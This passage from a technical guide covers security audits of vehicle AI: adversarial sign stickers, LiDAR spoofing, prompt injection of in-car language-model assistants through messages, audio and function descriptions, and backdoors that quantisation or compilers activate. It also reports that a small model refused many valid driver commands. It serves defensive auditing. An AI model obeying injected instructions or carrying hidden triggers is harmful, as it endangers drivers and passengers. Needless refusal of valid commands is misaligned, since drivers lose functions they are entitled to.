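LiDAR attacks can also mislead a car about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three common positioning programs on real ground vehicles. Whether a false LiDAR reading affects the driving depends on the rest of the system. *SoK* (2025), which traces sensor attacks through to the car's behaviour, finds that a ghost object leads to braking if the system gives LiDAR more weight than the other sensors and the ghost appears close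 to the car for long enough.

### Tests that make a model look safer than it is

A model can seem robust only because the attack used to test it was weak. In the 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues trained one attack on a narrow range of sign sizes and again on a much wider range. Its average success rate against the same detector fell from 70.5% to 51.9%. None of the original attacks came with source code, so the researchers rebuilt them and checked one against its published result. Their version scored 61.0%, close to the original 63.5%. An auditor should check a rebuilt attack in the same way before reporting that it fails on the supplier's model.

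Free attack libraries such as Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox reduce the risk of programming errors. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, one of which doesn't use gradients, and has few settings to get wrong. However, it tests faint changes to the inputs of image classifiers, so an auditor has to adapt it or use other tools to test stickers and object detectors. The audit record should give each attack's version, number of steps and number of restarts.

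Some defences only hide the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. If a supplier rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the calculated gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't improve the attack. But the model may be as easy to fool as before. An attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, or estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different pictures. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of rounding did little to stop their posters.

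Converting a model to lower numerical precision can accidentally make it look more robust than it is, because rounding can hide the gradient used to calculate attacks. To check for this, the auditor should calculate attacks on the full-precision model and run them on the converted one. If those attacks succeed but attacks calculated directly on the converted model fail, conversion has probably hidden the gradient without making the model more robust.

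A defence can also stop attacks by making the model detect fewer signs of any kind, genuine or fake. Ma and colleagues tested NutNet, which cut the attack success rate to 44% but left the recogniser finding only 4% of genuine signs. They also tested NAPGuard, which preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack working 83% of the time. An audit report should therefore include both the attack success rate and the detection rate for genuine signs.

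Suppliers may also know the test in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a carmaker could tune a system to react to the standard dummies used on test tracks but not to pedestrians who look different. A supplier that knows which 20 stickers the auditor uses can add them to its training data. The auditor should keep some stickers secret and generate new ones for each version of the model the supplier delivers. If the model resists the known stickers but not the new ones, the supplier has probably trained for the test.

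The following checks catch many of these problems in a few hours of computing.

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Set the permitted change to zero | Success equals the model's ordinary error rate | An error in how the test program prepares pictures or counts successes |
| Increase the permitted change in steps | Success rises or stays level, and approaches 100% when nearly any change is allowed | A weak attack or a hidden gradient |
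| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many small steps do at least as well | A badly set step size or a hidden gradient |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | White-box attacks do at least as well | A hidden gradient |
| Double the number of steps and restarts | Success barely changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Replace the pattern with random noise of the same size | Noise does much worse | The model is generally unreliable, or the attack is weak |
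| Attack an undefended model that is known to be weak | High success | An error in the test program |

A mathematical proof can replace some of these tests by guaranteeing that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. This guarantee is called *certified robustness*. *Position* (2025) argues that certification methods still need much more work before companies can rely on them to secure AI in use. Each certificate also covers only one kind of change, so a certificate for faint pixel changes would not guarantee that the model gives the same answer when a sticker is added to a sign.

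### How many trials are enough

The earlier rule of dividing three by the number of tests approximates an exact formula. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5%, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.07, or 299 trials.

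| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If the attack succeeds once, the auditor needs 473 trials in total, rather than 299, to claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%. The auditor should set the number of trials in advance, because testing until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence claim.

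By the same formula, a few runs can establish little. An attack that fails three times in a row, as in 28 of the combinations in the NDSS study, could still work up to 63% of the time. After ten failures in a row, it could still work up to 26% of the time. The low overall success rate is still informative, but it doesn't establish that a particular car is safe from a particular attack.

Trials have to be independent, so 300 frames from one drive past a sign don't count as 300 trials, because the light, the angle and the sign are almost the same in every frame. Separate passes on the same afternoon are better if the car's sign memory has cleared between them, and passes in different weather are better still. If each pass took ten minutes, 299 passes would take about 50 hours. An auditor could use thousands of digital tests to find the few most dangerous patterns, then test only those on the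 track.

If attacks fail in all 299 test runs, the result supports a success rate below 1% for the patterns and conditions tested. It doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker who fails can change the pattern and try again. In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulations, the original attack on one detector failed in all 30 runs, ten at each of three speeds. If the auditor treated those as 30 equivalent trials, the formula would support a success rate below 10%. Redesigned attacks on the same detector succeeded in 19 of 30 runs: one at 25 mph, eight at 30 mph and all ten at 35 mph.

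The auditor should therefore give a skilled team a fixed time to adapt its attacks to the complete system, including the tracking and any defence. The team picks its best attack, and the auditor measures its success rate in new trials, because the trials used to pick it would overstate that rate. In a hypothetical example, the report could then state that two specialists with access to the model's weights spent four weeks without finding a sticker that changed the displayed speed limit. This result doesn't limit what other attackers could achieve, but it is more relevant than 299 trials of an old attack.

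### Security problem or ordinary unreliability?

Some researchers doubt that calculated attacks deserve this much effort. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested driving models with noise, fog and extreme lighting but left out gradient-based attacks, which it says "remain largely confined to academic settings". Fog and glare are part of routine driving, and tests with them are easy to repeat. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for arguing that an AI system is safe, lets a developer show that resistance to attacks isn't relevant to the intended use, if a team of experts approves the argument. It also questions the technical benefit of testing and hardening models against such attacks.

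The low success rates in the NDSS study support this view, and an integrator with a limited budget should test fog before laser attacks. But tests of ordinary reliability depend on knowing how often each condition occurs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) shows how this works for a camera-based emergency brake. It starts from a limit of one failure per billion hours and adds up the failure rates for different disturbances, each weighted by how often the car meets it. A scratched lens causes many failures but is rare, so it gets a low weight. A sticker designed to fool the recogniser is also rare across the road network, but a traffic survey can't supply a weight for it because an attacker can put it where a wrong speed limit would do the most harm.

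*PaniCar* (2025) describes how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles can stop driver-assistance systems from detecting the vehicle ahead, and links the problem to 16 documented crashes between Teslas and emergency vehicles. The failure is usually accidental, but an attacker could also cause it by switching on such lights when a particular car approaches.

An auditor can often use a control test to distinguish a reliability defect from a vulnerability to attack. For each calculated sticker, the auditor puts a plain sticker of the same size, colour and position on an identical sign. If the recogniser misreads both signs equally often, it has a reliability defect that ordinary vandalism or dirt could trigger, and the integrator should fix it whether or not an attack is likely. If it misreads only the sign with the calculated sticker, the finding belongs in the TARA with an attack feasibility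 rating.

Tracking filters out brief, random errors, so a car can be reliable in everyday traffic and still fail against a pattern designed to outlast the filter. This is another reason to treat calculated attacks as a security problem. In the stop-sign simulations, the original attack caused violations in about 18% of runs across different tracking and braking settings, and the redesigned one in about 98%. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) investigates how other safety functions can limit the harm. The auditor should therefore test the whole vehicle with those functions on and off.

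The integrator can also change the tracking, but a change that protects against one attack may make another easier. If the example car stores a speed limit only after five consistent readings, a fake sign has to fool the recogniser for longer. But a real sign also needs five good readings, so an attacker can hide it more easily. The auditor has to repeat both tests after such a change.

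## Testing in-car voice assistants built on language models

The cabin assistant may be easier to attack than the sign recogniser, where somebody has to design a pattern and put it beside a road. An outsider may only need to send the driver a message, because the assistant's language model receives the driver's requests and other people's text as one stream of words.

### How a cabin assistant works

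In the example assistant, a speech-to-text program transcribes the driver's request. Other code adds the standing instructions, the recent conversation, a description of each vehicle function and any content the request needs, such as a new message. The language model uses all this text to produce a reply, a function call or both. A function call is a short structured text, such as the name of the window function with the window to move and its new position. Ordinary code carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may make further calls before it answers.

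The small model in the car and the bigger one on the supplier's servers may respond differently to the same hostile message, so the auditor runs the tests with the car's data connection both on and off. Some newer models process sound directly, so the auditor has no transcript of the input.

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis from BMW's research group and the Technical University of Munich, adds two more parts. Assistants can keep a long-term memory of the driver's preferences, and they can exchange messages with other companies' assistants, for instance to book a restaurant. Google's protocol for these exchanges authenticates the sender, but the receiver has to check the content.

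### Where outside text and sound get in

| Entry point | Who can use it | When the assistant takes it in |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and emails | Anyone with the driver's number or address | When the driver asks for new messages |
| Calendar entries | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | When the driver asks about the day |
| Web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | During a web search |
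| Other companies' assistants | That company, or somebody who has broken into its systems | During a booking or traffic query |
| Cabin sound | Passengers, the radio, a loudspeaker near the car | While the microphone is on |
| Function descriptions | The supplier, or somebody who can edit its files | With every request |

The last row is easy to overlook. *FuncPoison* (2025) attacked AI agents for automated driving by hiding instructions in their function descriptions, which the agents treated as trusted.

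Stappen and colleagues distinguish the route by which hostile text reaches the assistant from the event that makes the assistant read it. A message can sit unread for days until the driver asks an innocent question. A tester therefore plants the text first and then talks to the assistant for several turns, as an ordinary driver would. In some of the Gemini attacks that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated, nothing happened until the user thanked the assistant, which then opened the windows of the flat.

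Because of that delay, blocking vehicle commands only while the assistant reads a message aloud does not stop the attack. The hostile text stays in the conversation afterwards, so the block has to last until the code has removed that text. If the assistant has saved the text to its long-term memory, the block has to cover later trips too.

### Listing and limiting the functions

The audit starts with the functions the assistant can call, because they determine the most harm an injected instruction can do. The auditor reads the supplier's function list, compares it with the commands that the vehicle's software actually accepts, and asks about any difference. For each function, the auditor also notes the vehicle states in which calling it would be dangerous.

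A crash in China that involved no attack shows why the vehicle's state matters. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 was on a highway at night and asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. The headlights went off instead, and the car hit a barrier. The carmaker then sent out an update and, as quoted by Global Times, said drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), some Zeekr cars also switched off their headlights while driving when told to turn off all lights, whereas Xiaomi's cars did so only in Park.

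The integrator can remove a risky function, restrict it to certain vehicle states or make the driver confirm it. Confirmation is the weakest of these safeguards. Stappen and colleagues warn that a busy driver may approve a request without thinking, and cite research in which drivers stayed distracted for up to 27 seconds after a voice interaction ended. An injected instruction can also make the confirmation question misleading if the model words it. If the system accepts a spoken "yes", a loudspeaker can supply it. Fixed code should therefore write the question from the actual function call, and the driver should answer by pressing a button.

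### Testing injected instructions

The auditor sends hostile text through every entry point and logs each function call, including calls that the vehicle refuses. Small differences in the test set-up can greatly change the result. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested a general-purpose agent 20 times at each of five points in a task. The attack succeeded 12 times when the hostile text arrived with the first function result, twice at the third, and never at the fourth or fifth. With only 20 trials, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

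A single refusal is also weak evidence, because the same model may answer differently next time. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each task in CAR-bench, a simulated in-car assistant with 58 functions and 19 policies, three times without an attacker. GPT-5.5 solved 87.7% of the tasks at least once but only 59.9% all three times. As an illustration, if a model refused a hostile message nine times out of ten and each attempt were independent, someone who sent ten messages would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

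Wu and colleagues also wrote reusable guidance for the assistant, which raised its score from 59.9% to 94.5% on the tasks they had used to develop the guidance. Their entry, which used a newer model, scored 70% on the organisers' hidden tasks. The auditor should therefore keep some test messages secret, as with the stickers.

Testing with fixed attack messages is only a start, since attackers adapt. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cut the average success rate of attacks on general agents from 73.2% to 8.7% by combining filters, stricter instructions and further checks. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated. *AutoPI* (2026) cites earlier work on twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The auditor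 should therefore allow time for adapted attacks, as in the sign tests, or use a tool that writes them automatically.

### Sound, passengers and languages

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hostile speech into recordings of a user's ordinary request. They made 2,160 samples with ten methods, some inaudible to people, and played them to 11 models with simulated functions. The models followed the hostile instruction 49% of the time on average. Whispered instructions worked in 6% of attempts, while instructions in a language the user might not understand worked in 72%.

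Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 27%, but it also carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when it was not under attack. A model that fails at most ordinary requests will also fail to carry out some hostile ones, so the audit report needs both figures.

The researchers built a defence that separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests with bus noise in the background, but on 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking, which may be closer to the noise in a car full of passengers.

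For the example assistant, the auditor repeats the tests in every language the carmaker supports and in a few it doesn't, because the underlying model may understand those too. The tests should include dialects and requests that switch language halfway. The auditor should run audio tests in the real cabin, using the car's own microphones, with the radio on and passengers aboard.

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, studied what a model does when a passenger, a child or an unknown voice gives a command. Each of their 202 scenarios combined a command with a speaker, a vehicle state and a set of available functions. The model could carry out the command, refuse, ask what the speaker meant, require confirmation, leave the driver to do it by hand, treat the case as an emergency, or report that it had no such function.

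In 161 scenarios, the assistant should not have carried out the command. Three large cloud models each wrongly carried out two or three of these commands, and a model with 8 billion weights carried out 22. A model with 3 billion weights, the size of the small model in the example assistant, carried out only six, but it also refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have obeyed. When given general safety advice instead of detailed rules, it made no dangerous mistakes, but it also refused all 41 of those valid commands.

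None of these experiments attacked the language-model assistant of a production car. Afroze and colleagues used written scenarios with perfect transcription, and CAR-bench is a simulation. Liu and colleagues used simulated functions and a smartphone, and Nassi and colleagues attacked assistants on phones and in homes. The nearest evidence from a real car is an older demonstration, mentioned in the survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), in which inaudible voice commands manipulated several features of an Audi. The published success rates can guide the choice of tests, but they can't replace results from the assistant under audit.

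### Testing for disclosure of personal data

The auditor fills a test account with invented contacts, addresses and appointments, each containing a unique made-up word. After every injection test, a program searches for those words in spoken replies, outgoing messages, web requests and anything sent to another company's assistant. A person should also read a sample of this output, because the model may leave out the made-up word when it translates or summarises a record.

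A web request can send out data in its address. Nassi and colleagues made Gemini open a phone's browser and contact a server they chose. The auditor should block such requests even if the vehicle computer's network permissions would also stop them.

Attackers don't need to know much about the victim. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that knowing the names of the user and the model raised attack success by 4.1%, while the wording of the attack made a significant difference.

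An assistant can also disclose private information when no one is attacking it. Stappen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that announces a psychiatrist's appointment while the driver's coworkers are in the car. To test for this, the auditor asks for messages and appointments while passengers are present, then switches to another driver's profile and asks again. The assistant should not return any of the marked records after a factory reset, such as one done before a sale or the next rental.

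### The functions of the example assistant

Suppose the supplier described five functions, but its list contains two more, for sending a reply and saving a preference. Testers make 300 varied attempts to trigger each function through outside text or sound, with the integrator's limits in place. The test driver does not press any confirmation button. All entries are illustrative.

| Function | Harm if an outsider triggers it | Permission | Calls by the model | Actions by the car |
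|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set temperature | Discomfort, drained battery | 16 to 28 °C | 38 | 38, all in range |
| Lower windows | Distraction at speed, theft when parked | Button | 22 | 0 |
| Start navigation | Wrong destination | Spoken "yes" | 31 | 9 |
| Open charge port | Tampering | Parked, unlocked and button | 17 | 0 |
| Read out messages | Passengers hear private text | Button | 14 | 0 |
| Send a reply | Leaked data, fraud in the driver's name | Removed | 27 | 0 |
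| Save a preference | Hostile text returns on later trips | Fixed choices, no free text | 19 | 0 |

Navigation fails the test because in nine attempts the model asked a vague question, the driver said yes, and the car set off for an address from a stranger's message. The integrator should show the destination on the screen and require a button press to confirm it, and the auditor should then repeat the 300 attempts. The temperature result is acceptable if the integrator can tolerate a stranger warming the cabin to 28 °C.

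Even when the design requires a button press to approve a request, drivers can press it by mistake. Before accepting the design, the auditor should have people use it in a driving simulator and count how often they approve a request they never made.

### Why limits outside the model are stronger evidence

The model's refusals show only how it responded to the messages testers tried. A limit enforced in ordinary code has far fewer cases to test. The charge port, for example, depends on three conditions (parked, unlocked, button pressed), so there are eight combinations. The auditor bypasses the model, sends the "open" command directly to the code that enforces the limit, and checks that the port opens in only one of the eight. The result doesn't depend on how a message to the model is worded, and it still holds if the supplier replaces the model.

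Afroze and colleagues argue that even two or three mistakes in 161 scenarios matter for windows and heating, because rare errors recur often across a fleet. For example, if a million cars each received five commands a day and one in 10,000 commands led to a wrong action, the fleet would produce 500 wrong actions every day. The researchers want separately enforced permissions and vehicle-state checks before any function runs.

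The enforcing code also needs an audit. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes 25 fixed checks built around a language model for CAR-bench. For example, if the model turned on the air conditioning while a window was more than 20% open, the checks required it to close the window. With the checks, the share of 30 hidden tasks solved at least once in three tries rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, but the share solved every time rose only from 50.0% to 53.3%. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is too slow for most drivers.

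Their system is built for reliability, and two of its design choices would be faults in a security barrier. If a check crashes, it does not block the model's draft, and after the last revision the program releases the draft without checking it again. An auditor can test a supplier's code for the same faults, for instance by disconnecting the speed signal and confirming that the windows stay shut.

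Fixed limits can't stop a voice assistant from acting on a valid command that the driver didn't intend. A rule would accept a wrong address as long as it is valid, so navigation also needs clear confirmation from the driver.

### When the provider changes the cloud model

The AI developer can replace the bigger model overnight, and Regulation 156 probably doesn't treat that as a software update. The new model may be easier to attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of hostile instructions, compared with 60% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer can also change a model's standing instructions or filters without changing its name. *The Living Risk Hiding in Automotive Supply Chain*, an article by the security vendor VicOne, warns that companies can lose track of which model versions are in use. Wallace Ruiz would tie a certificate to the configuration that the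 evaluators examined, so the certificate would no longer match if the model were replaced.

The integrator's contract should require a fixed model version, notice before any change, and access to the old version while the auditor tests the new one. Each reply from the server should carry a version number so that the car can disable the riskier functions if the number is unfamiliar. However, the provider supplies this number, so it doesn't prove which version produced the reply.

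To check whether attacks that used to fail now work, the integrator can send a set of hostile messages to the live service every day from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. It should compare the function calls rather than the wording of the replies, which varies anyway. If an attack now works 5% of the time, 59 independent attempts a day give the integrator a 95% chance of noticing within a day. If it works 1% of the time, the daily chance is about 45%, so detection could take several days.

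Freezing the model also delays fixes. The contract can allow urgent security fixes at short notice, provided the riskier functions stay off until the integrator has rerun its tests. If the provider won't agree to give notice of changes or supply version numbers, the integrator can still use the cloud model to answer questions, but shouldn't let it call vehicle functions.

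## What an automated tool must verify in the vehicle

The model file an auditor tests is rarely the file the car runs. The integrator converts it for the vehicle's chip, packages it in an update and installs it beside software that may be newer than any the audit covered. An automated tool can check whether the installed model still corresponds to the audited one, but its pass criteria depend on how much conversion normally changes a model.

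### How conversion changes answers

A common conversion, called *quantisation*, stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. The converter picks a scale *s*, often the largest weight divided by 127, and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*. If the largest weight is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.0124 becomes 2, which stands for 0.010. The sign recogniser's weights shrink from about 100 megabytes to 25. The values the model computes between input and output usually need scales too, and the converter sets those by running the model on a few hundred sample inputs, called calibration inputs.

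Each rounding error is small but can change a close decision. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text model with four common converters and compared every answer with the original model's. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every answer. The 8-bit image classifiers that kept roughly their original accuracy changed 2.4% to 4.1% of answers. One changed 4.07% of its answers but lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, because it corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Two versions made with the same converter but calibrated on different pictures disagreed on 3.4% of inputs.

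The chip also affects a model's output. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit classifier on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer arithmetic routine agreed on all 1,000 pictures, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. On a Qualcomm accelerator for phones and cars, an 8-bit model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip's software ignored the scales in the file. Another maker's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer. Shin also converted an object detector of a different design, and its detection score fell by 43%. The score for small objects fell by 77% to 85%, which is worrying for a component that has to read distant road signs.

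Most conversion failures are easier to notice than wrong outputs from a model that seemed to convert successfully. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) traced 48.4% of the faults it examined to conversion, but conversion seemed to succeed and then produced an unexpected model in only 4.1% of those. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) also found wrong outputs after apparently successful conversions, mainly in artificial test models. A tool has to check for these silent failures because engineers will usually find the others themselves.

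### Planted behaviour that conversion activates

An attacker can train a model so that a trigger has no effect at full precision but works once a converter has rounded the weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an early version of this attack on a small image classifier. At full precision, the classifier was about 83% accurate, the same as a model with an ordinary backdoor. After conversion to 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

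The cabin assistant's small model is exposed to the same attack. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), conversion can make some language models behave harmfully without any trigger in the text. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes such a model and waits for others to convert it. An insider who knows the integrator's conversion method can tailor the attack to it.

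A malicious converter can also compromise a model that was clean when delivered. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tampered converter that plants a backdoor by manipulating how it rounds the weights. The original file doesn't change, so its hash and signature still match.

Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. Compilers reorder calculations to make them faster, and rounding can make (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that amplify this difference when a trigger is present. They tested six image models with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of processor. The trigger worked at least 96.6% of the time after compilation and about as often as random guessing before it. Four backdoor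 detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing them on such pictures would have missed the backdoor.

Auditors can't rely on their usual detectors to find backdoors in the converted file. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five detectors on backdoored classifiers, one of them for traffic signs. The overall detection rate was 20% at full precision and fell to zero at 8 bits, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time. In a 4-bit test that rounded the weights but kept the calculations in floating point, Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, though not in the other one.

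An auditor can do the same with the recogniser's 8-bit weights and search for triggers in both this version and the original. This may reveal backdoors that rounding activates. To find backdoors that depend on a particular compiler, the auditor has to test candidate stickers on the compiled model.

### The tool's checks

The tool performs ten checks. Some run in the build pipeline, the automated system that converts and packages software. Others need a hardware bench, where the real vehicle computer is connected to a power supply and a simulated vehicle. A few can run in customers' cars.

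| Check | Evidence | Pass rule | Usual false alarm | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find every model | File contents, programs that load AI libraries, accelerator activity | Every model is on the approved list | Old version in a spare update slot | All three |
| 2. Match hashes | Hash of each installed file | Exact match for this car and software version | Approved list is out of date | All three |
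| 3. Trace the conversion | Signed build record, second build | Record leads to the audited file, and the builds match | Timestamp inside the compiled file | Pipeline |
| 4. Run reference inputs | Outputs, running time, processor used | Same answers as the approved build | New library version rounds differently | Bench; short set in parked cars |
| 5. Offer bad packages | Result of each installation attempt | Car accepts the valid package and refuses all others | Test unit accepts development keys | Bench |
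| 6. Match libraries to known flaws | Installed versions, vulnerability databases | No known flaw that an attacker can reach | Maker fixed the flaw without changing the version number | All three |
| 7. Check what the model's process can reach | Permissions, attempts to send messages | Only listed messages and addresses get through | Diagnostic service left on in a test unit | Bench |
| 8. Check storage and debug ports | Encryption settings, attempts to connect | Weights unreadable outside the chip, ports locked | Port open on an engineering sample | Bench |
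| 9. Check logs | Records of events that the tool caused | Every event appears with the right version and time | Clock reset after a flat battery | Bench; reading only on the road |
| 10. Sign the report | Raw results, tool version, skipped checks | Valid signature, and no unfinished check counted as a pass | Expired certificate | All three |

The tool must test a sample computer on the bench and also check the individual car, because a workshop may have installed different software in that car. The in-car check should do little more than read files and run short tests while the car is parked, since offering a customer's car a damaged update as a test could leave it unusable.

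### Finding the models and tracing each conversion

Model weights can be stored inside an ordinary program or an encrypted archive, so a search by file name can miss them. The tool should also monitor which programs load AI libraries or use the accelerator. Because some models load only when a function needs them, the tool plays road video to the camera input on the bench, plays speech to the voice assistant and switches on each driver-assistance function while it records what loads. This may reveal a model that nobody has audited, such as one for driver monitoring.

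For each model it finds, the tool looks up the hash on the approved list. The list should pair each converted file with the audited file it came from and the library versions it needs. A hash match does not show that the conversion was faithful, so the tool also follows the build record back through the converter version, settings and calibration inputs to the hash of the audited file.

Because a tampered converter can produce a normal build record, the pipeline should convert the model twice, on separately maintained computers with separately obtained copies of the converter. If the two files differ only by a timestamp, the tool can exclude that field from the comparison. If the weights differ, the integrator shouldn't ship either file until someone has explained why. Two matching builds don't rule out a flaw in the official converter, which both computers would share.

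### Comparing outputs on the real chip

The reference inputs are used in two comparisons with different pass rules. The first compares the converted model with the audited source. Some answers will change, so the integrator has to set limits on the changes and then repeat the important audit tests on the converted model. The second compares an installed copy with the recorded outputs of the build the integrator approved, on the same type of chip, and the answers should be identical. In Shin's tests, the same file gave the same 1,000 answers on two different boards with the same integer routine, so a changed answer suggests a different file, library or processor.

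Rane's results show that accuracy alone is a poor pass rule for the first comparison. Rane proposes testing with *probes*, inputs on which the source model's two most likely answers are almost tied. Testing with the 200 most nearly tied pictures from a separate pool detected all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers, and raised no false alarms on the 27 exact conversions. Testing with 200 random pictures detected 95% of the 40. In one 8-bit conversion, the answer changed on 51 of the 200 probes, compared with 10 of 200 random pictures.

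Rane's rule of flagging a conversion if any probe changes works well at full precision. At 8 bits, it would flag nearly every image model, including ones the integrator could reasonably accept. The integrator can still use the probes to compare several 8-bit builds and choose the one closest to the audited model. Rane ran the phone converters' models on desktop-type processors, so the vehicle's chip may give different rates.

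The reference set for the sign recogniser should contain enough pictures of each sign type, some borderline cases, and the altered signs from the audit. The tool should feed in complete camera frames so that the comparison includes the cropping code. Shin found that changing how pictures were resized and cropped shifted accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantisation did.

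The tool also has to confirm that the intended processor ran the model. In one of Shin's tests, software listed the graphics processor as available but ran the model on the main processor. The only visible sign was the time per image, 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41, so a tool that didn't check timing could have approved outputs from the wrong processor.

Suppose the integrator converts the recogniser to 8 bits and tests it on 2,000 reference pictures (all figures are illustrative). The converted model agrees with the audited one on 1,994 of them, or 99.7%. That is a higher rate than any 8-bit image model achieved in Rane's study, and it would satisfy a rule that requires 99% agreement.

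All six mismatches are stop signs that the converted model classifies as 80 km/h signs. The set contains 80 stop signs, so conversion changed the answer for 7.5% of them. If mismatches occurred at random across the pictures, the chance that all six would be stop signs would be about 1 in 300 million. The conversion therefore affects stop signs in particular, and the converted model fails the audit.

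The pattern doesn't prove sabotage, because the calibration pictures may have included hardly any red signs, leading the converter to choose scales that suit other signs. To find the cause, the auditor first runs the full-precision model on the same chip. If the mismatches disappear, quantisation caused them. The auditor then converts the model again with more stop signs among the calibration pictures. If the six signs share a feature, such as a yellow sticker, the auditor treats it as a possible trigger and tests it on other signs.

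A better pass rule sets a limit for each sign type and allows no new errors on signs where a misreading could cause a crash. The number of pictures still limits what the auditor can conclude. If a test on 80 pictures of stop signs finds no mismatches, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that conversion changes the model's output on fewer than about 4% of such pictures.

### Trying to install altered and older packages

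A signature doesn't stop an attacker from installing an old version, because the old package has a valid signature too. If version 2.4.0 of the recogniser fixes a weakness, an attacker may try to reinstall 2.3.0.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Tesla's home charger had no mechanism to prevent firmware downgrades, so somebody standing next to it could use old firmware as part of an attack. Tesla then gave each firmware image a security number and programmed the charger to refuse any image with a lower number than the one it had stored. Synacktiv's *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* describes how the company, which had found the original flaw, also found a way around the new check. A tool that only looked for a downgrade check in the settings would have passed the updated charger.

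The tool therefore has to try real installations on the bench, through every route that can deliver an update. It starts with a valid new package as a control. According to Intecs Solutions' (2021) summary of Regulation 156, a car may install an over-the-air update only if it has enough power. Without the control, the tool could mistake a failure caused by a low battery for a package being rejected on security grounds.

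Next, the tool tries to install a package with one changed weight, a package signed with the wrong key, a genuine older package, and a genuine package for a different car. After each attempt, it checks the hash of the running model, because an error message doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

The tool also cuts the power halfway through a valid update. Regulation 156 requires the car to be able to restore its software after a failed over-the-air update, so the car needs a way to return to an earlier version. An attacker could try to exploit this by deliberately making an update fail. The car should therefore return only to the version that was running before the attempt, and only if the integrator still approves that version.

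### Network access, ports and logs

The sign recogniser's process needs to receive camera frames and report signs, but not to send braking commands or contact the internet. The tool compares the process's permissions with a short list of allowed messages and addresses, then tries to send forbidden messages from that process on a test bench. For the assistant, the tool tries to reach each vehicle function by bypassing the code that enforces the limits.

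This test is still needed on newer vehicle networks. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in new standards for connecting computers inside vehicles. The flaws could let attackers take control of driver-assistance functions. If a model's process can send messages on such a network, the receiving computer may handle a message unsafely even if the message's address looks correct.

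For storage and debug ports, the tool can use the checks that Roberts and colleagues list from Chinese national standards. These cover exposed debug interfaces and how they authenticate users, secure boot, software integrity, access control and logging. *Secure boot* means the computer checks the signature of its software before starting it. The tool should try to connect to each port and to start altered software, because a setting marked "on" may have no effect.

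The installation attempts also test the logs. The tool has the exact time it offered each bad package, so it can check whether the log records the time, the version and the refusal. It should then try to delete an entry with the permissions of the model's own process. If the deletion succeeds, an attacker who takes over the model could hide the evidence.

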